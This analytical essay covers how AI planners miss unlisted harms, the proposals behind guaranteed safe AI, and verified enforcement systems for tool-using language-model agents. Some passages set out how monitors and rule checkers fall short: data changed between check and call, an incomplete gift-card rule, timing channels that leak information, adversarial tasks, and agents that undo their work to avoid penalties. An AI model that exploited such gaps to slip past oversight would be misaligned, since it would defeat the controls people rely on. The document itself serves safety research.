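Planners rarely choose at random, though. They usually look for a short or cheap plan, and this raises the share of harmful plans if doing harm saves effort. Take the extreme case in which every harmful plan that passes the test is cheaper than every harmless one. A planner that draws ten accepted plans independently and keeps the cheapest will choose a harmful one unless all ten are harmless. The probability of a harmful choice is then

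$$1 - \left(\frac{70}{76}\right)^{10} \approx 56\%$$

If cost is unrelated to harm, the figure stays at 7.9%, and if harmful plans cost more, it falls. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that plan with learned models, describes the same effect. Optimisation can amplify a model's errors because it searches for the actions with the best predicted results. The earlier *squeeze* action is an example, since the planner preferred it only because the model omitted the risk of corruption.

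Avoiding harm often takes extra steps, such as making a backup or taking a longer route. In simulations from *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a robot that ignored damage to grass crossed a city at an average cost of 36, compared with 51 for one that knew about the damage. The opposite happened in the video game Freeway, in which the agent is a chicken crossing a road. Being hit by a car is the harm, and it also pushes the chicken back. The agent that ignored this harm had a much higher cost than the one that knew about it.

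A designer has to model the cars in Freeway anyway, because they stop the chicken from reaching its goal. Damage to grass does not slow the robot down, so a designer who thinks only about the task can easily leave it out. The omitted harms are therefore likely to include many that make a plan more efficient. Weld and Etzioni's planner is less exposed to this problem than an optimising one, because it accepts any plan that reaches the goal and satisfies the constraints.

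### Learning about harm from feedback

An agent can also learn about omitted harms after people start using it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) surveys research on *negative side effects*, the undesired effects an agent's actions have alongside the intended ones. For example, a self-driving car may splash pedestrians because its model does not treat driving fast through a puddle as a problem. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. According to the survey, this problem emerged only after the product was in use in Asia.

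In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) proposed that the agent learn a penalty for side effects. It collects feedback on its actions, trains a program to predict the penalty for each action in each state, and then plans again. The agent prioritizes its task over avoiding side effects, the reverse of Weld and Etzioni's priorities. The designer sets a *slack*, the amount by which the agent may do worse at its task to avoid harm.

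*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), by the same researchers, describes how to calculate the slack. A program solves the task once with all the actions and once without the harmful ones, and takes the difference in cost. If a robot can push a box across a rug in 20 steps and around it in 23, the slack is 3. If there is no way around, no finite slack is enough. In the paper's tests, the slack was typically within 15% of the cost of the task.

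They tested the method on small simulated grids. In one set of problems, a robot had to push a box quickly without dirtying certain surfaces, and in the other a car had to avoid splashing pedestrians. Mild damage carried a penalty of 5 and severe damage a penalty of 10. They compared several kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | gives the exact penalty for a random action in a random state | people rarely know exact penalties |
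| Strict approval | rejects every harmful action the agent asks about | does not distinguish mild from severe harm |
| Lenient approval | rejects only severely harmful actions | the agent never learns about mild harm |
| Corrections | watches the agent and replaces harmful actions | needs constant supervision |
| Demonstrations | shows how to do the task safely | gives no information about states that the person does not visit |

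Corrections needed the least feedback. Random queries and strict approval reduced the harm considerably after 500 answers. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but giving the agent more of them did not always minimise the harm.

These results depended on the agent being able to observe what caused the harm. In another test, Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from the robot's state description, since the robot does not need it to push a box. The robot then learned much less from the feedback. For example, if a rug covers a fifth of the floor and pushing the box across it carries a penalty of 10, a robot that knows only whether it is pushing the box receives a penalty of 10 for some pushes and 0 for others. It cannot tell these pushes apart, so it predicts a penalty of about 2 for every push. It has no reason to go around the rug, because a longer route means more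 pushes.

The researchers propose instead that a person change the surroundings, for instance by moving the rug or covering it with a protective sheet, so the robot's model need not include rugs. In their box-pushing test, a simulated helper could choose from 24 changes. After watching the robot complete the task at most five times, the helper found a change that prevented the damage where it was avoidable. Learning from feedback failed in the same test because the robot's variables did not include the rug. But changing the surroundings requires someone who recognises the damage and can rearrange the room.

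Anand and Saisubramanian's later method lets the agent choose where to ask for feedback and what kind to request. The agent starts by explicitly assuming that its actions have no side effects, as planners implicitly do about unlisted effects. It then asks mostly about the kinds of situation where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. In the city with the grass, its average cost rose to 49, close to the 51 of the agent that knew about the damage from the beginning. However, its variables already included grass and puddles, and the simulated feedback was always immediate and accurate.

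Some harms result from what several agents do together. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) gives robots a joint penalty for such harm and divides it among them. A program estimates each robot's share from what would have happened if that robot had behaved differently.

### Can an agent avoid harms that nobody listed?

Instead of learning about each harm separately, an agent could try to change as little as possible. Lindner and colleagues describe this with a formula that subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

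$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer specified, $b_t$ is a baseline state, such as the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing, and $d$ measures how far the current state $s_t$ is from $b_t$. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much this difference matters.

Doing nothing is a poor baseline for an agent driving a car on a motorway. Penalizing changes from that baseline can also make an agent undo its own work. In one example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a change. The agent can therefore collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

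Klassen and colleagues apply the idea to planning by counting the facts a plan changes that the goal does not require it to change. If the goal is only to have a complete report in the archive, this rule favours copying the report over moving it, since copying leaves the original in place. But the rule does not protect last year's report, because that file has no variable and changes to it are not counted.

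Klassen and colleagues also consider plans that preserve what others can do. In their example, a truck leaks oil wherever it drives, and a beaver and a raccoon cannot cross the oil. If the truck takes the direct route to a factory, it prevents the animals from reaching three possible goals. If it cleans up some of the oil on its way, it blocks only one. The planner can find this plan because the model includes oil and its effect on animals. They note that hand-written planning models often lack the symbols needed to represent side effects.

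Even a penalty for a known harm may prevent only part of it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% among favours designed as traps. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%.

The agent can also ask the user. In a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, described in the 2020 survey, the agent first looks for a plan that changes none of the features it is unsure about. If there is no such plan, it asks which features it may change. But it cannot ask about last year's report if it has no variable for that report.

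Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, point out an exception. A planner can show the user several different plans to choose from. A user who knows that *move* overwrites files can then reject a plan that would do so, even though the model cannot represent the problem. This takes effort and works only if the user thinks of the danger.

An agent could also prefer actions it can undo. Weld and Etzioni observe that reversibility often makes tidying easy, since compressing a file reverses decompressing it, and a few steps clean up most kitchen messes. But an action may be reversible only in the model. If the agent moves the new report back out of the archive, all three of the archive model's original variables return to their earlier values, but the old report is still gone.

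*Task Success Is Not Enough* lists the changes that the user has authorised for each task and counts any other change as damage, which reverses the usual assumption about unlisted changes. An omission from this list causes a false alarm instead of a missed harm. The method checks the changes that the agent actually made, so it works as a test or an execution monitor, but like any monitor it misses damage that its records do not show. A planner that compared only its predicted changes with the list would still miss an effect that its model left out.

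A more detailed description of the world reveals more harm but also many more changes that do not matter. If the archiving agent counted every changed byte on the disk, it would detect the overwritten report, but it would also count every timestamp and log entry. Lindner and colleagues warn that a penalty for change can keep an agent from doing anything if its ordinary actions alter too many details. Lowering the penalty lets the agent act again, but may also let it do real damage.

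A backup does not require anyone to decide which changes matter. If the agent copies the whole disk before the first move, the user can recover last year's report even though nobody thought to protect it. But the copy covers only what is on the disk, so it cannot undo the sending of an email.

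## What is established when an AI system is called provably safe?

Some researchers want developers to prove that an advanced AI system is safe before anyone relies on it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests cannot justify enough confidence, because testers may miss serious failures. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Under their alternative, *guaranteed safe AI*, the developer supplies a proof that the system is safe, or a calculated limit on the risk, and other people can check it.

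### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The framework has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the archiving agent, the outcome model is the world model. The specification could be that the report reaches the archive within three steps, and the verifier could be a program that checks the table of distances.

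Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to include every potential effect "relevant to the safety specification", and to over-approximate these effects if feasible. This requirement serves the same purpose as the transfer condition.

The requirement covers only relevant effects, so if the specification mentions only the new report, the model may leave out the loss of last year's report. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide collectively which risks a specification should limit, but someone in that discussion still has to think of the risk to last year's report.

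"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models on six levels by how much safety each would provide. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited it, and at level 4, somebody has proved that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics. At level 5, there is no world model, and the specification must hold in every possible world. "The agent never sends a purge command" can meet that standard because it concerns only the agent's actions, but "the report survives" cannot, because in some possible world a fire destroys the disk that holds the report.

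Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made a stronger claim in a 2023 paper subtitled *The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks). Dalrymple and colleagues describe the proposal as building complex systems from simple components, such as sensors and chips, each with a proof based on physics that it works as specified and reveals any tampering. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that a system that never makes false claims, and that people assume never makes them, must fail to solve some planning and verification problems that humans can provably solve. This is a separate limit, which would apply even with a perfect world model.

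### Has the difficulty only moved?

Critics soon repeated the objection that Smith and Fetzer had raised about computer programs. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but nobody had proved that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. He thinks it would be more reasonable to use formal models for rough estimates of failure rates.

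Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a related objection in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the framework leaves the safety problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because the developer must now convince people that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers work directly on what could go wrong and why.

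Hatfield-Dodds's alternative also has the qualification problem, because a list of threats can be incomplete just as a list of outcomes can. Moving the difficulty into a model can also help, since other people can inspect the model and find mistakes. But he is right that the proof provides no evidence that the model is correct.

Both sides agree that nobody can prove much about the billions of numbers inside a large AI model. Omohundro therefore proposes a *gatekeeper*, a simple program between the AI system and the world. The AI system submits each action with a proof that it meets the specification, and the gatekeeper lets the action through only if the proof is correct.

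### Does a useful over-approximation exist?

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model only has to be a sound over-approximation. For example, it could put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact value.

This is correct but incomplete, because "below 50 degrees" is still a claim about the world that needs evidence. The limit must also be tight enough to be useful. "Below 5,000 degrees" is easier to defend, but it cannot show that a machine that fails at 100 degrees is safe.

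Ammann's main example is a program that checks whether a virus could infect people. Dickson had argued that this would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann replies that a virus has to enter a human cell, so it is enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. She acknowledges that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

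The test is far easier than simulating a body, but it is sound only if the list of surface proteins is complete and any errors in predicting how proteins interact are on the safe side. It also covers only infection, so a DNA sequence that codes for a poison could pass.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro describes a simpler approach. A biosafety board lists the DNA sequences that a synthesis machine may produce, and the developer proves that the machine cannot produce any others. The model then needs almost no biology, because it treats every unlisted sequence as dangerous. This is a crude over-approximation, but it works for anyone who needs only the listed sequences. The approach relies on the board to list only safe sequences.

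Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people's behaviour as nondeterministic, so that the specification must hold whatever people do within a stated set of possibilities. If other users of the archive may do anything, they may delete the report as soon as it arrives, and the agent cannot guarantee that it survives. But if the operating system stops them from changing the agent's folder, the model can leave the rest of their behaviour open. An over-approximation can therefore be useful even when people are unpredictable, if something reliably limits what they can do.

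Such a limit is much harder to find for a conversation. Ammann proposes one for an AI system that might manipulate its users. The verifier would accept an answer only with a proof that it is the unique correct answer. The system could then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This limit holds only in a model that leaves out the time the system takes to answer, which a commenter pointed out could also carry information. If people could distinguish eight delays, each answer could convey three more bits.

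Ammann accepts that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, but thinks it suits fields with well-established science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. In another comment, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful, sound over-approximations are feasible. He also complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood settings when discussing feasibility but to the dangers of general AI when discussing importance. The list of permitted DNA sequences shows that his first criticism is too sweeping, but neither side offers a working example for open-ended conversation.

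### Monitoring, time limits and unavoidable assumptions

Ammann's second answer is that a monitor can detect when the world departs from the model and switch to a more cautious controller. She mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how accurate this approximation is, but a monitor could compare the ball's real motion with the prediction.

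Hatfield-Dodds favors monitoring but says it would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee, which is true only if the guarantee is unconditional. ModelPlex, for example, monitors the conditions its proof depends on. Monitoring is less useful for an agent that sends email, because a single message may do all the damage.

Another suggestion is to verify a system for a limited time and then verify it again. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate the risk as for the 200-step plan, so it grows with every step. If a system takes one step per second, then for a 99% chance that the guarantee holds for an hour, the model can be wrong at most about once in every 360,000 steps. For a year, the limit is about once in every three billion.

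Renewing the hourly guarantee does not avoid the stricter requirement. A year has 8,760 hours, so a 99% guarantee renewed every hour gives a guaranteed probability of only $0.99^{8760}$ for the whole year, which is practically zero. Short guarantees help over a long period only if each new check uses new evidence to correct the model, or stops the system when the model no longer fits.

The third answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. However, the model makes explicit only the assumptions its designer has noticed.

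Testing relies on a different kind of assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a driverless car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, although the upper limit at 95% confidence is about three per million. They add that this conclusion may fail if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. But testers don't have to list every possible cause of an accident beforehand, so a test can reveal outcomes that a world model omits.

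Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a model accurate enough to carry out such a plan may not be accurate enough to verify safety. The system only has to predict that one plan will work, and can adjust it along the way, whereas a verifier has to rule out every harmful result of every plan it approves.

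### How ARIA changed its programme

The British research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas and first directed by Dalrymple. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

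Ammann, who now directs the programme, explains in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof because AI had progressed faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the programme would probably have selected none of the teams competing for the original funding, because he expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

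According to the thesis, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA says on its programme page that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. It cancelled a planned funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes, and is giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

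A gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems whose owners use it, whereas verified software can protect its users from attackers who follow no rules. The over-approximation can also be more useful for verified software. A proof about a firewall can cover any message an attacker might send, because the firewall determines what happens next. The thesis cites an earlier American programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

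ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, and does not present it as a concession to critics. The thesis still includes energy, transport and medical devices among its later targets. It describes plans with "checkable guarantees relative to a formal model". ARIA also notes that as AI systems take over proving, people's trust has to rest on the specifications and assumptions. It therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions, as well as monitors that check whether new observations are consistent with the model.

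### Two language-model agents with formal guarantees

Language-model agents act by calling *tools*, such as programs that look up an order or issue a refund. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a program that enforces rules about these calls, such as requiring the agent to identify a customer before it opens the customer's order.

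Agent-C records every tool call and its reply. When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C reads the relevant stored data and uses a logic solver to check whether the record, with this call added, could still lead to a run that obeys every rule. If not, the language model has to propose something else. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally obeys the rules. The theorem does not cover runs that end in an error, for instance because the agent never closed a file that a rule required it to close.

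This proof doesn't require a list of what each tool may do, because the rules concern only the calls, the replies and the data that Agent-C reads. The guarantee is therefore close to level 5 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. To apply it to the world, Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the stored data. If another program reassigned an order just after Agent-C checked who owned it, the agent could show the order to the wrong person, even though the record would contain no broken rule.

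The rules can also omit part of the policy they represent. In the retail example, a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formula in the paper accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", so by itself it would allow a refund to another customer's gift card.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 165 customer-service tasks, with another language model playing the customer, and on 34 tasks in which the customer tried to make the agent break the rules. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of runs that obeyed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. The agent caused no harm in the adversarial tasks, with harm defined as making a sequence of calls that the researchers had listed as malicious.

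*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also verifies a plan before the agent acts. The language model writes the plan as a branching flowchart, and an automatic verifier checks that every tool call is valid, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path follows the rules. If the plan fails a check, the language model can try to repair it up to eight times.

Soteria's world model is a set of *contracts*, one for each tool. A contract states what the tool requires and what is true of its result. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and return a confirmation number. The proof assumes that these contracts are accurate. If a result violates its contract, Soteria stops the run because the proof is no longer reliable.

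The contracts do not cover effects missing from a tool's result. If a tool also cancelled a companion's booking but returned only the booking the agent asked about, Soteria would not detect the extra cancellation. Soteria also lets the agent retry a call after a network timeout. If a refund went through before the connection dropped, the retry could pay it again unless a rule or the payment tool prevents this.

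He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks involving airline bookings, retail orders and computer files. It never broke a written rule, while no other method obeyed all the rules in more than 93% of tasks in any test. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative, but it cost more than twice as much. Although it also obeyed every rule on the file tasks, its success rate there was only between 9.3% and 18.6%, depending on the language model.

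On the airline tasks, verifying plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with one language model and from 27 to 24 with another, partly because the agent does not have to follow its plan. Violations fell to zero only when He and colleagues added a monitor that blocks forbidden calls.

This monitor enforces the same written rules that define a violation, so a perfect score shows that the monitor works but not that the rules are complete. He and colleagues report that they corrected some rules and added missing ones while checking their results, so the final score does not show how many omissions would remain in a new set of rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also raises the question of whether existing security tests record enough information to evaluate such rules. If a log doesn't record who owns a gift card, no monitor that replays the log can detect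 a refund to the wrong person.

### What a complete claim must state

Kamath and colleagues write that Agent-C "achieves perfect safety (100% conformance, 0% harm)". A complete claim would name the property they proved and state what the proof and tests depend on.

| Part of the claim | What it must state | For Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Model | which description of the world the proof uses | the record of tool calls and the stored data, which no other process changes |
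| Vocabulary | which facts the model can express | the tools' names, inputs and replies, and the stored facts that Agent-C can read |
| Listed outcomes | what may follow each action | any reply from a tool; other effects only if they appear in data that Agent-C reads |
| Evidence of coverage | how anyone checked the model and the rules against the world | 165 ordinary and 34 adversarial tasks, all simulated |
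| Monitor | which departures the system can detect | calls that would break a rule; no check for changes to the data between reading them and making the call |
| Fallback | what happens when something goes wrong | the language model tries another call or gets an error message; nothing reverses completed calls |
| Time horizon | how long the guarantee lasts | one run, from an empty record to a normal ending |

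The claim could then read: "In any run that ends normally, the recorded tool calls satisfy the written rules, whatever the tools return. The rules also hold for the stored data at the time of each call, provided no other process changes the data. In 34 simulated adversarial tasks, the agent made none of the call sequences we had listed as malicious."

The result in the last sentence is weaker evidence than "0% harm" suggests. If the 34 tasks were a random sample of attacks and the agent attempted each one once, the result would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 8% of such attacks succeed. Real attackers will look for an attack that the rules do not cover, rather than choose one at random.
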